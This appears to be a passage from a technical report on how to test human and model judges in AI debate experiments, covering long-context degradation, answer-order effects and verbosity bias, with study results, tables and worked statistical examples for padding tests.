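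Comparisons of early and late verdicts should allow for practice, which can hide fatigue by making judges better as they go. Khan and colleagues limited this by giving judges no feedback on their results after training. Comparing verdicts before and after a break also helps, because a rest should reduce tiredness without removing what the judge has learned. Judges' written explanations can reveal accidental selections. In about 4% of wrong debate verdicts, the explanation supported one answer but the judge had selected the other by accident. A confirmation screen could catch many of these slips.

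Finally, experimenters can pool the verdicts of several judges. Khan and colleagues raised accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98% this way, but each judge had read a newly generated debate on the question, so pooling evened out the debaters' mistakes as well as the judges'. In 67% of the wrong verdicts, the debater defending the correct answer had chosen poor quotations. Much of the gain may therefore have come from having several debates, though the researchers left this open.

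Carro and colleagues pooled votes from groups of three judges who had read debates on the same narrow topic. Individual judges in the experiments that supplied the votes were right between 54% and 63% of the time, while majority voting reached 62.5% and confidence weighting 65.3%. Three independent judges with 60% accuracy would reach only 65% by majority vote, so pooling helps little when judges are barely better than chance. Discussion didn't improve accuracy in the all-human groups, which was 63.0% before the judges talked and 62.2% afterwards. It is therefore better to collect votes separately, from judges who reach the case at different points in their sessions, so that no question depends entirely on people at the end of a long day.

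## Testing whether a model judge can use a long transcript

A model judge's weakness is long-context degradation, which can occur within a single transcript. The checks for fatigue don't apply to it because it processes its fiftieth transcript of the day the same way as its first.

### Why text that fits may go unused

Language models read through a mechanism called attention. To produce each new token, the model scores every earlier token for relevance, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and draws on each token in proportion to its weight. If the decisive passage has score s and the other tokens have scores s₁, s₂ and so on, the weight of the passage is

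exp(s) / [exp(s) + exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …].

Suppose exp(s) is 1,000 for the decisive passage and each other token adds 1 to the denominator. The passage gets 50% of the weight among 1,000 other tokens, but only 1.6% among 60,000. A model might, however, score filler so low that each token adds only 0.007. Then 60,000 tokens of filler add 420, and the passage keeps 70% of the weight. One competing passage that looks just as relevant adds another 1,000 and cuts the share to 41%. This is only a sketch, because real models repeat the calculation many times in parallel and over many layers, but it shows how the kind of text added can matter more than the amount.

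Where information appears in a transcript can also affect how well a model uses it. The classic evidence is *Lost in the Middle* (2023), in which Nelson Liu and colleagues moved the relevant information around within a long prompt. According to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), models did best when the information was at the beginning or end and much worse when it was in the middle, even if their developers had trained them for long inputs. In a debate, this would favour points made in the opening speeches and the last replies over an exchange in the second of three rounds. The models in *Lost in the Middle* are now several generations old, so the result is a reason to test for the effect but a poor guide to its size today.

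A judge may also have to combine scattered facts, such as a quotation in round one, an objection in round two and a concession in round three. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on inputs of 128,000 tokens and more. Several did well on the easier tasks, but all got much worse as the tasks became harder. A model's success at finding one sentence in a very long input is therefore weak evidence that it can reason over many.

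Extra text can reduce how much a model reasons. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), a few hundred tokens of irrelevant text shortened the average reasoning of the open-weight model Qwen3.5-27B by 18%, and longer additions shortened it by half. Accuracy on a set of mathematical olympiad problems fell as a result, mostly on the medium and hard ones. A judge could find the decisive passage in a long transcript and still think about it less carefully than it would in a short one.

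### Tests that change only the length

Long tasks are usually harder than short ones in other ways, so a fair test of length must keep the task the same. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) split short problems into the evidence and the question and inserted up to 30,000 tokens of filler between them. The problems covered school mathematics, multiple-choice questions, programming and simple sums. In a separate run, they asked the models to copy out the evidence and question word for word, to check that the models could still find both. With 30,000 tokens of essays as filler, the small model Llama-3.1-8B copied 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, yet its accuracy on these problems was 24.2% lower than on the short versions.

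The essays might have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces. Llama and a second small model, Mistral-7B, still lost at least 7 points on every task at 30,000 tokens. When the evidence came after the spaces, right next to the question, the models still lost up to 20 points. The researchers then masked the filler so that the models could not attend to it, and both still lost at least 7.9 points on every task.

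The blank spaces affected larger models less. At 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics and about 3 or fewer on the other tasks, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on mathematics and lost no more than 4 elsewhere. Claude lost 6 points or fewer on three tasks but 68 on the multiple-choice questions. Because this large drop occurred on only one task, it looks more like a failure to answer in the expected way than a gradual effect of length.

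*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) comes to nearly the opposite conclusion. It tested whether models could look up a key's value in inputs of 512 to 32,000 tokens, where the rest of the input was either neutral text or statements in the same format as the evidence. Even 32,000 tokens of neutral text did not harm a model with only 1.5 billion parameters. But a single statement giving the key a different value multiplied the loss by 9 to 110, and more such statements did more harm at the same total length. The paper also rejects masking as a way to isolate the effect of length, possibly because masked tokens still increase the distance between the evidence and the question.

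The two results may both be right, since looking up a value requires less of a model than solving a problem with it. Two other experiments also suggest that length is not the main cause. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) gave models batches of items to process and added irrelevant text to each item, which more than doubled the average input length. With the number of items fixed, success rates stayed about the same, and the position of the irrelevant text within each item made little difference. *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (2026) padded questions with several kinds of irrelevant material. Most of the difficulty came from choosing among many similar options, although some models did much worse when the padding was English prose.

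The distinction between neutral and rival text is crucial in debate because the opponent's job is to supply rival claims, often about the same characters, dates or lines of code as the correct side's evidence. A judge that handles 30,000 tokens of neutral padding could still fail on 5,000 tokens of competing quotations.

Average accuracy can also stay stable while individual answers change. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) put between 10 and 10,000 tokens of meaningless text in front of exam questions and found that some answers became right while others became wrong, so the average barely changed. Irrelevant text in a question-and-answer format affected the models most. It matters to someone relying on a particular verdict whether a few pages of irrelevant text would change it, even if the judge's overall score would stay the same.

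### How models judge long material

Unlike these experiments, *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested models as judges. It used LongJudgeBench, a set of 1,944 judging tasks with expert verdicts. The texts to be judged include research reports, scientific surveys, stories, medical reviews and long chains of reasoning. They average 9,250 tokens, whereas the seven earlier benchmarks in the paper's survey average less than 450.

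Chen and colleagues compared four methods of judging, in which the judge received the task and the text alone, or with a rubric (a list of criteria), a reference (such as a correct answer or an expert's report), or both. The table gives the average percentage of verdicts that matched the experts'. It leaves out the stories, which had no references, so that all the columns cover the same tasks.

| Judge | No aid | Rubric | Reference | Both |
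|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 58.0 | 62.1 | 67.4 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59.8 | 58.0 | 66.5 | 64.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 61.2 | 62.1 | 65.0 | 60.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 59.4 | 62.3 | 61.2 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 53.5 | 55.2 | 59.1 | 60.8 |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 47.4 | 49.0 | 54.8 | 54.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.0 | 52.5 | 47.9 | 45.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 36.8 | 41.7 | 47.4 | 55.5 |

These scores are poor, but a score below 50% does not mean that the judge did worse than chance. On several datasets, the judge scored each text separately, and Chen and colleagues counted a tie as an error if the experts had preferred one text. They also counted refusals and inputs that overflowed the context window as errors.

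In the dataset closest to debate, judges decide whether the final answer in a long piece of reasoning is correct. They were right 55% of the time on average without help and 82% with a reference answer. The 55% figure is more relevant to debate, because a debate would be unnecessary if someone could supply a reference answer. However, a debate judge would also have an opponent's criticism to use.

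LongJudgeBench provides weaker evidence about the effect of length. Chen and colleagues sorted the texts in each dataset by length, divided them into quarters and compared the accuracy of four strong judges across the quarters. Accuracy generally fell with length on the scientific surveys, the chains of reasoning and one of the two sets of research reports. It peaked in the second quarter on the other set of reports and did not decline on the stories, while the trend on the medical reviews differed between judges. Longer texts within a dataset may cover harder subjects, so even the consistent declines may not be due to length.

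Many judges were also inconsistent. When Chen and colleagues swapped the order of two medical reviews, GPT-5.2 contradicted its first verdict 56% of the time and Kimi-K2.6 23% of the time. A judge that often picks the text in a certain position will score close to 50% at any length, which can hide an effect of length.

Long-RewardBench, introduced in *LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), tests whether a judge can read a long document and decide which of two answers to a question about it is better. Tang and colleagues tested four open-weight judges on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, with 150 items in each of seven length ranges. Most did well on inputs shorter than 1,000 tokens, but by 4,000 tokens all four had dropped below 50%. At 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.3-70B scored 0% on one task. Guessing between two answers would score about 50%, so a score of 0% suggests that the model had stopped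 giving usable verdicts. Tang and colleagues found that judges often ignored the required format on long inputs, or gave an explanation that contradicted their verdict.

More recent judges do much better on the same benchmark. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) compared generative models with decision models, which return a probability for each option without writing any text. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts on the 216 items short enough for Kev-4B, a decision model with 4 billion parameters.

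| Judge | 4K tokens | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of items | 59 | 59 | 48 | 41 | 9 |
| Kev-4B | 78.0 | 59.3 | 56.2 | 56.1 | 44.4 |
| Jev 1.14 (decision model) | 78.0 | 66.1 | 66.7 | 61.0 | 77.8 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 72.9 | 76.3 | 75.0 | 58.5 | 55.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, reasoning | 79.7 | 71.2 | 64.6 | 73.2 | 66.7 |
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 83.1 | 84.7 | 72.9 | 80.5 | 88.9 |
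| GPT-5.6, reasoning | 84.7 | 84.7 | 77.1 | 80.5 | 77.8 |

Kev-4B lost almost 19 points between 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, while GPT-5.6 without reasoning averaged 81% and showed no steady decline. With 59 items at each of those lengths, the 95% margin of error on Kev-4B's drop is about 16 points, so there probably was a drop, but its size is uncertain. The last column is weak evidence because it has only nine items. Each item changes a score by 11 points, and GPT-5.6's eight correct answers are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 52% to nearly 100%.

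The items also differ from one length to the next, so the test does not hold the task fixed. Tang and colleagues derived the correct verdicts partly from automatic scores, such as the overlap between an answer and a reference answer, so some of the strong judges' apparent errors may be mistakes in the answer key.

### Arguments and dialogues

Most of the evidence on arguments comes from older models. In *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B to rank the arguments in a debate by strength. They compared each ranking with one from a formula that raises an argument's score for each argument supporting it and lowers it for each one attacking it. The models saw only the text, so they had to infer which arguments attacked which. A correlation of 1 would mean that a model's ranking matched the formula's exactly, and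 0 would mean that the two were unrelated.

One set of debates came from the three acts of the play *Twelve Angry Men*, which contained 39, 33 and 11 arguments. The average correlations were 0.10, −0.02 and 0.25 with plain instructions, and rose to 0.33, 0.28 and 0.43 with worked examples of step-by-step reasoning. The models did best on the shortest act both times, but three acts of one play are a small sample, and the acts differ in more than length.

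For 19 shorter debates on various topics, averaging 13 arguments each, Sanayei and colleagues split the arguments into quarters by length and by position.

| Quarter of arguments | By length, plain | By length, worked examples | By position, plain | By position, worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest or earliest | 0.42 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Second | 0.26 | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| Third | 0.11 | 0.69 | −0.04 | 0.67 |
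| Longest or latest | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.19 | 0.51 |

With plain instructions, the models were best at ranking the shortest arguments, but worked examples removed nearly all of that difference. The models given worked examples did best on the middle of the debate and worst on the opening, perhaps because judging an early argument means keeping track of everything said about it later. *Lost in the Middle* would predict a different pattern. Each quarter contains only about three arguments per debate, so the exact figures are noisy, but it would be a mistake to assume that models always do worst in the middle.

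When Llama 3 70B was given worked examples, shuffling the arguments also lowered its correlation, from 0.45 to 0.34 on the short debates and from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play. The model seems to have relied on replies coming soon after the claims they answered, as they do in a normal transcript.

Most models seem able to judge a single speech. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) had 23 models rate 631 opening speeches, which averaged 614 words. Fifteen people had each rated the speeches on a five-point scale. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters did consistently worse, while some of the larger ones agreed with individual human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other. But an opening speech has no replies to track, and 614 words is shorter than most full debates. *DebateBench* (2025) used transcripts of entire parliamentary debates, and GPT-4o,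 o1 and Claude Haiku 3.5 all predicted the human judges' verdicts unreliably. It did not test the same debates in shortened form, so the errors could be due to the debates' difficulty rather than their length.

### When a longer transcript helps

More text can also contain more evidence. In *ObjexMT*, Kim, Ha and colleagues (2025) asked six models to state a speaker's underlying aim after reading a dialogue. For all six, accuracy rose steadily from the shortest quarter of dialogues to the longest. The dialogues came from three collections of very different difficulty, which may explain much of the rise. The longest quarter began at only 4,000 characters, or roughly 700 words, so the results compare too little context with enough and don't cover lengths at which long-context degradation becomes likely.

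The extra text has to be relevant to the decision. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge that could see the source material behind an answer caught about 32 percentage points more of the errors than a judge that saw only the answer. Adding only a reference answer did not improve detection. A debate judge could similarly benefit from a longer quotation that shows a sentence in context, but not from a third restatement of the same claim.

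The net effect of a longer transcript on a model judge depends on how much evidence each additional page contains. As with human judges, only a test that adds text without adding evidence can separate the effect of length from the effect of added evidence.

### Which debates are long enough to matter

Most debate experiments use transcripts much shorter than those at which these problems appear. Khan and colleagues allowed 900 words, or about 1,200 tokens. Even a 1,000-word transcript is only about a third of the 4,000 tokens at which Kev-4B still matched much larger judges. The average text in LongJudgeBench is about eight times as long as one of these debates. Khan and colleagues' model judge also did well when it read the full stories, which are several times as long as the debates. If a strong, recent model judges a 900-word debate badly, length is unlikely to be the main reason.

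Long transcripts are more likely to be a problem for small judges, and experimenters often choose a weak judge on purpose. A small model's performance could start to drop at 8,000 tokens, or about 6,000 words. A debate can reach that length if the judge also sees the source document, if the debaters quote long stretches of code, or if the protocol allows a dozen rounds of several hundred words.

Strong judges need testing on transcripts of tens of thousands of tokens, particularly if the verdict depends on combining several facts. GPT-5.6's results were steady when it chose between two answers about a document, with no opponent trying to confuse it. The PredicateLongBench results suggest that a model that does well on an easy task may not do well on a harder one of the same length.

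### A padding-and-position test

The test begins with debates whose correct answers are known and whose outcome depends on an identifiable exchange, such as a claim, a quotation that refutes it and the reply. The experimenter cuts each transcript down to the opening statements and that exchange, then checks that the judge usually decides this short version correctly. If it doesn't, testing it on longer versions won't show much about the effect of length.

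The next step is to add neutral material in stages, bringing the transcript to, for example, 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. Good padding, such as undisputed background or accurate quotations about other parts of the story, resembles real debate but favours neither answer. Tang and colleagues used a similar method to build training data. They reduced a long document to its critical passages, obtained a verdict on those, and then put the discarded passages back to reach the desired length. Both debaters should receive the same amount of padding, so that a preference for longer text can't affect the verdict. To check that the padding is neutral, the experimenter can show it to the judge without the decisive exchange. The judge should then pick the correct answer no more often than it does from the opening statements alone.

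At each length, the experimenter puts the decisive exchange near the start, in the middle and near the end. The claim, the quotation and the reply should stay together and in order, because Sanayei and colleagues' shuffling experiment suggests that separating them would add a second difficulty. The experimenter should also run every version twice, swapping the two sides the second time, in case the judge favours whichever answer comes first.

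A second set of transcripts should use competing material at the same lengths, such as plausible but irrelevant quotations about the same characters, or weaker arguments for the wrong answer that the decisive exchange already refutes. If accuracy falls only in this set, the judge can handle length but not competing material, and a word limit will help only by keeping that material out.

The experimenter should plot accuracy against length, with a separate line for each position and each kind of padding. They should also record how many verdicts changed from the short version, and count refusals, overflows and unreadable answers separately. In Subramanian's comparison, the decision model d1-ultra scored 0% at 64,000 tokens because its window holds only 32,000, though it was right on 73.8% of the items it could answer. A judge with that problem needs a larger window or shorter transcripts,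 and its low score doesn't measure how well it reasons.

### A worked example

Suppose an experimenter has 200 debates, half with the correct answer first, and takes one verdict on each version of each debate. On the short version, of 1,200 tokens, the judge is right in 180 debates (90%). These invented figures show its accuracy with neutral padding.

| Length | Exchange at start | In the middle | At end |
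|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 89% | 86% | 90% |
| 32,000 tokens | 87% | 78% | 88% |

For a single percentage p from n debates, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n]. This gives 4 points for the short version and 6 points for the 78%. But the same debates appear at every length, so it is more precise to count the verdicts that changed. If b debates went from right to wrong and c went from wrong to right, the change in accuracy is (b − c)/n, with a margin of error of

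1.96 × √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n.

Suppose that with the exchange in the middle of an 8,000-token transcript, 18 of the 200 verdicts become wrong and 10 become right. Accuracy falls by 4 points, with a margin of error of 5.2, so there may be no real loss. But 28 verdicts (14%) have changed, which would matter to anyone relying on a single verdict. At 32,000 tokens, suppose 34 become wrong and 10 become right. Accuracy then falls by 12 points, with a margin of error of 6.3, and chance is unlikely to explain the loss.

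The experimenter should next check whether the order of the answers affects the verdict. Suppose that at 32,000 tokens the judge got 92 of 100 debates right when the correct answer came first, but only 64 of 100 when it came second. If the short version showed no such gap, the judge is choosing the first answer when it loses track of the argument. Judging each transcript in both orders and sending those with conflicting verdicts to a person would catch many of these errors.

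To plan the size of the test, let q be the share of verdicts expected to change and d the loss that the experimenter wants to detect. The number of debates needed for an 80% chance of detecting it is roughly

n = 7.84 × (q − d²) / d².

If 15% of verdicts change, detecting a loss of 5 points takes about 460 debates. If 20% change, detecting a loss of 10 points takes about 150. The longest group in Subramanian's comparison has nine items, which is enough to detect only a very large loss.

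If the judge loses accuracy, one more run can help find the cause. Du and colleagues had models copy out the relevant evidence, then solve the problem from that copy alone. This raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7% with 26,000 tokens of essays as filler. A debate judge could copy out the key claims, quotations and replies from both sides, then decide in a fresh prompt that contains only those. If its accuracy recovers, it could find the decisive exchange but couldn't use it properly in the long transcript. If the exchange is missing from the copy, the judge never picked it out, and the transcript needs to be shorter or better organised.

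## Measuring whether a judge favours the longer side

To measure verbosity bias, an experimenter has to make one side of a transcript longer without changing its content. Padding both sides equally tests whether a judge can cope with length, but it can't reveal a preference for the longer side. Verdicts from ordinary debates are a poor substitute because longer speeches usually contain more content.

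### Length and evidence

A simple model makes the problem precise. Suppose a judge's leaning towards one side depends on how much more relevant evidence that side presents, E, and how many more words it writes, L:

leaning = aE + bL.

The weight a is how much the judge values evidence, and b is the verbosity bias. If b is zero, extra words make no difference unless they add evidence. If b is negative, the judge prefers shorter text.

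Debaters who write more tend to quote and rebut more, so E rises with L. If each extra word brings k units of evidence on average, then E = kL and

leaning = (ak + b)L.

Comparing only lengths and verdicts measures the judge's verbosity bias plus the effect of any extra evidence the longer side includes. Suppose each extra quotation raises a side's chance of winning by 10 percentage points, and debaters fit in one more quotation for every 50 words. A side that writes 100 more words will then be 20 percentage points more likely to win, even if the judge has no verbosity bias.

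The model leaves out clarity. A speech that makes every point twice has the same evidence as one that makes each point once, but it is harder to follow, so a judge may be right to mark it down.

### Padding, cutting and correlation

In a padding test, the experimenter adds filler to one side and checks whether the verdict changes. This is the only one of the three usual tests that varies L while holding E fixed, so it comes closest to measuring b. Its weakness is that the filler may add a new argument or make the speech tedious. A judge might also ignore obvious repetition but be swayed by more skilful wordiness.

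In a cutting test, the experimenter removes real content from one side. A good judge should prefer the complete version, but so would a judge who likes length. The test therefore can't detect verbosity bias, but it can identify a judge who has no preference between padded and unpadded speeches only because they don't respond to content either.

The third test correlates length with victory in ordinary debates. It needs no new transcripts and covers the speeches debaters actually write, but it measures ak + b. Comparing only debates in which both sides used the same number of verified quotations helps, though one quotation may be worth more than another. A correlation near zero can also mislead. If every speech is about 100 words long, lengths vary too little to reveal a bias that would matter at 300 words.

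*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) sets out how different kinds of judge should respond to padded and cut pairs. The last column of the table adds the correlation to expect if longer speeches contain more evidence.

| Judge | One side padded | One side cut | Length and victory in ordinary debates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows length alone | Prefers the padded side | Prefers the complete side | Longer side wins more |
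| Weighs content | No preference, or prefers the shorter side | Prefers the complete side | Longer side wins more |
| Responds to neither | No preference | No preference | No link |

Only padding separates a judge who follows length from one who weighs content.

### Longer speeches before a GPT-4-Turbo judge

Khan and colleagues ran the main experiment on length in debate speeches. They ran it after letting a debater revise its speeches in response to another model's criticism. The revised speeches won more often but were also much longer, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the changes in content or the extra length explained the higher win rate.

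They therefore ran a tournament on 291 questions with six players. These were Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo, with instructions to write 100, 200 or 300 words per speech. GPT-4-Turbo was the judge. The researchers turned the results into Elo ratings, which are scores computed from wins and losses. If one debater's rating is d points higher than another's, its expected share of wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

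so a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

Ratings rose markedly with the number of words. Khan and colleagues concluded that the judge had a verbosity bias, favouring long arguments even when they were of lower quality. Claude sometimes wrote 70 words more than instructed, which made the groups less distinct, but this would normally weaken the trend.

The tournament alone doesn't justify their conclusion. A debater with 300 words can add evidence as well as filler, and the judge had good reason to value quotations. In a separate experiment, the same judge model was most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with both quotations and arguments, and least accurate with arguments alone. Better evidence may therefore explain some of the rise in ratings.

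In their main tournament, the researchers calculated one rating for each debater when it defended the correct answer and another when it defended the wrong one. Calculating both ratings at each speech length could help show whether the judge favours length itself. Extra evidence should mostly help the correct side, while a judge's preference for length should help both. If going from 100 to 300 words raised the correct-side rating by 80 points and the wrong-side rating by 10, evidence would be the likelier explanation. If both rose by 45 points, verbosity bias would be more likely. This check isn't conclusive, because a debater defending the wrong answer can also use the extra words for misleading quotations.

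The tournament showed that a debater with more words had an advantage before this judge, which is reason enough for an organiser to give both sides the same word limit. It did not show how much of the advantage was undeserved, and the judge was a 2023 model.

### Preferences that can pass for verbosity bias

A judge may favour the longer side for a reason unrelated to its length. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (Liu, Liu and He, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for several such preferences. It used debates from debate.org, which averaged about 1,575 words over three to five rounds, and took the audience's vote as the correct verdict. GPT-4 agreed with the audience 86% of the time and GPT-3.5 82%. Two of the researchers judged 75 of the debates themselves and agreed with the audience 77% and 79% of the time.

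Liu and colleagues tested the effects of order and labels rather than length, but their results matter for measuring length bias too. They assembled 1,300 debates in which the side that spoke last had won exactly half the time. With the sides labelled A and B, GPT-3.5 picked the last speaker in 64% of its verdicts and GPT-4 in 55%. Both models also favoured whichever side the prompt listed second when it asked for the winner. Swapping the labels A and B changed 237 of GPT-3.5's verdicts and 40 of GPT-4's. GPT-3.5 showed little label bias with M and N, so Liu and colleagues attributed the effect to the common use of A and B as a ranking.

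If the last speaker in a debate writes more because they have more to answer, a judge who favours the last word will also favour the longer side. The resulting correlation between length and winning will look like verbosity bias. Padding one side's speeches avoids this problem only if the padded side speaks last, and comes second in the prompt, in half the cases.

These two judges are old, and newer ones are less sensitive to order. Formatting may now be a bigger concern. Soumik showed five judges the same content both as plain prose and with headings, lists and bold type. Four strongly preferred the formatted version, while two human readers chose it only 57% of the time. Longer answers often have more formatting, so a test that pads answers to measure length bias should keep their formatting unchanged.

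### Padded and truncated answers

Soumik also measured verbosity bias directly, with 50 pairs of short answers to questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge. One answer averaged 64 words. The other, which a model had expanded without adding new facts, averaged 178. A judge could choose either answer or call a tie. The score is

b = share of verdicts for the longer answer − share for the shorter one.

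The score runs from −1, for a judge that always picks the shorter answer, to +1, for one that always picks the longer, and a tie counts as zero. A judge that picks the longer answer 60% of the time, picks the shorter one 20% of the time and declares a tie in the remaining 20% scores +0.40.

For the cutting test, Soumik took 25 thorough answers averaging 485 words and cut each to about 40% of its length. The table gives b for three ways of prompting the judge, and how often the judge chose the complete answer over the cut one under the plain prompt.

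| Judge | b, plain prompt | b, step-by-step prompt | b, combined method | Chose the complete answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |

All five judges usually recognised a complete answer, so content influenced each of them. With the plain prompt, three preferred padded answers, GPT-4o was close to neutral and Claude slightly preferred the shorter answer.

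With only fifty pairs, the 95% margin of error on each value of b is up to about 0.27, so the preference for length is clear only in Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude's −0.12 could easily be due to chance.

In 16 of the 50 pairs, the supposedly expanded answer was shorter than the original. Soumik kept these pairs and scored them by actual length, so in about a third of the set the longer answer is the original rather than a padded version of it. In the rest, elaboration may have made a 64-word answer easier to understand, in which case preferring the longer version would be reasonable.

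### Prompts that made the preference stronger

The step-by-step prompt made the judge analyse both answers before deciding. The combined method added scores for accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. It also ran the comparison in both orders and declared a tie if the verdicts disagreed.

Neither method reliably reduced the preference for length. The combined method raised b for four of the five judges. GPT-4o's b rose from −0.04 to +0.28, equivalent to eight of its 50 verdicts switching from the shorter answer to the longer one. Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from +0.40 to +0.32, equivalent to only two verdicts switching the other way.

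Yet the same method raised the judges' overall agreement with human verdicts on a set of 400 comparisons, from 58% to 69.5% for Claude and from 63.5% to 71% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A prompt that improves agreement with people can therefore come with a stronger preference for length.

One possible reason is that length is easy to confuse with completeness and depth. Another is that careful prompting leads to fewer ties. On the human comparisons, Claude called a tie 24% of the time with the plain prompt but only 4% with the step-by-step one. A judge that can no longer call two equivalent answers a tie has to pick one, and length may be the most visible difference between them. Soumik found no method that reduced verbosity bias in every judge.

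### Stronger judges and newer judges

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared judges of different strengths on LLMBar, which has 419 pairs of answers in which the worse one is superficially appealing. They added the same harmless filler to answers and measured how sensitive each judge was to it. Sensitivity was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax models.

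This measure doesn't show whether the judges favoured or penalised the filler, so it isn't comparable with Soumik's b. The high figure for the small model, Qwen3-1.7B, is also hard to interpret. It chose the right answer only 46% of the time, and a judge that is close to guessing may change its verdict after almost any alteration. Still, the result is a warning for debate experiments that use a weak judge on purpose. The stronger judges were also sensitive to the filler, and Yang and colleagues recommend including a padding test in any report that relies on a model judge.

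The most recent and most careful test is in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026). It used 500 mathematics and science questions, each with one clear answer and one muddled answer, both of which reached the correct result. The test padded each answer in turn because an older benchmark had padded only the muddled one. Padding only the muddled answer can expose a judge that rewards padding, but it makes a judge that punishes padding look perfect.

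The filler restated what was already there. In one example, a solution that worked out the price of a pen grew from about 40 words to about 80 with no new steps. The table gives the share of verdicts that favoured the clearer answer.

| Judge | No padding | Muddled answer padded | Clearer answer padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86% | 72% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 97% | 95% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94% | 98% | 75% |
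| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 97% | 98% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96% | 97% | 85% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 98% | 87% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98% | 99% | 81% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo judged either answer more favourably when it was padded. All five judges from 2026 judged padded answers less favourably, although the prompt told them to ignore length. If the test had padded only the muddled answer, these five judges would have appeared almost flawless.

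Judges sometimes change their minds when nothing has changed, so Lukassen and colleagues also sent each original pair twice. They defined the excess as

excess = share of verdicts that padding changed − share that repetition changed.

GPT-6.1 Sol changed about 20% of its verdicts when the clearer answer was padded, but only about 1% when it judged the same pair again, a difference of 19 percentage points. The difference for the other four 2026 judges was between 10 and 17 points.

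The study also covered eight decision models, including Kev-4B. Most reacted less to padding, and their median accuracy fell from 99% to 94% when the clearer answer was padded. One, Clef Flash, still favoured padded answers.

Some of this punishment may be justified, because the two answers differed mainly in clarity and padding makes an answer less clear. But in a debate over a matter of fact, a decisive quotation proves as much in a repetitive speech as in a concise one, so a judge that turns against the correct side for repeating itself is making a mistake.

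Soumik's test and this one don't establish that judges have moved from liking length to disliking it. GPT-4o was close to neutral in both, which suggests that the tests are roughly comparable. But the other judges were different models, the filler was more repetitive in the later test, and only the later prompt is known to have told judges to ignore length. Both studies also used short answers rather than debates, where an opponent can point out that a speech is mostly repetition. An organiser therefore has to test whether a judge favours longer or shorter speeches.

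### Whether people prefer length

Evidence on human judges is older and less direct. Lukassen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Saito and colleagues, *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, which they say found that models preferred longer answers more than people did. Models have changed a lot since then. If strong model judges now penalise padding, people could favour longer answers more than models do.

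Comparisons between people and models also have to account for ties. *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) gave 21,690 pairs of answers in ten Indian languages to three people each and to a version of GPT-4. The people called more ties than the model. Ties pull Soumik's score towards zero. Someone who picks the longer answer 45% of the time, the shorter one 25% of the time and a tie otherwise scores +0.20. A judge that picks longer and shorter answers in the same ratio but never calls a tie scores +0.29. Comparing only the decided verdicts removes the difference.

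In debate, the detective-story study by Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues included wordiness, but its overall result combines wordiness with other devices.

A padding test would work on people if nobody sees two versions of the same debate. The experimenter can compare accuracy between judges who saw the correct side padded and judges who saw the wrong side padded. Each group needs about 160 verdicts for an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 93% and 83% accuracy. At 9.3 minutes per verdict, the two groups together would take about 50 hours, or somewhat more because padded transcripts take longer to read.

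### Auditing a judge

An audit should start from finished debates with known answers, in which both sides wrote about the same amount. Padding one side's speeches after the debate ends keeps the opponent's replies the same. The padding should restate points the speaker has already made, with no new quotations, rebuttals or formatting. Someone who doesn't know the verdicts should compare the padded and original versions and reject any pair in which the padding adds a point or obscures one. The judge should get exactly the same prompt as in actual use, since Soumik's results show that the prompt can change the bias.

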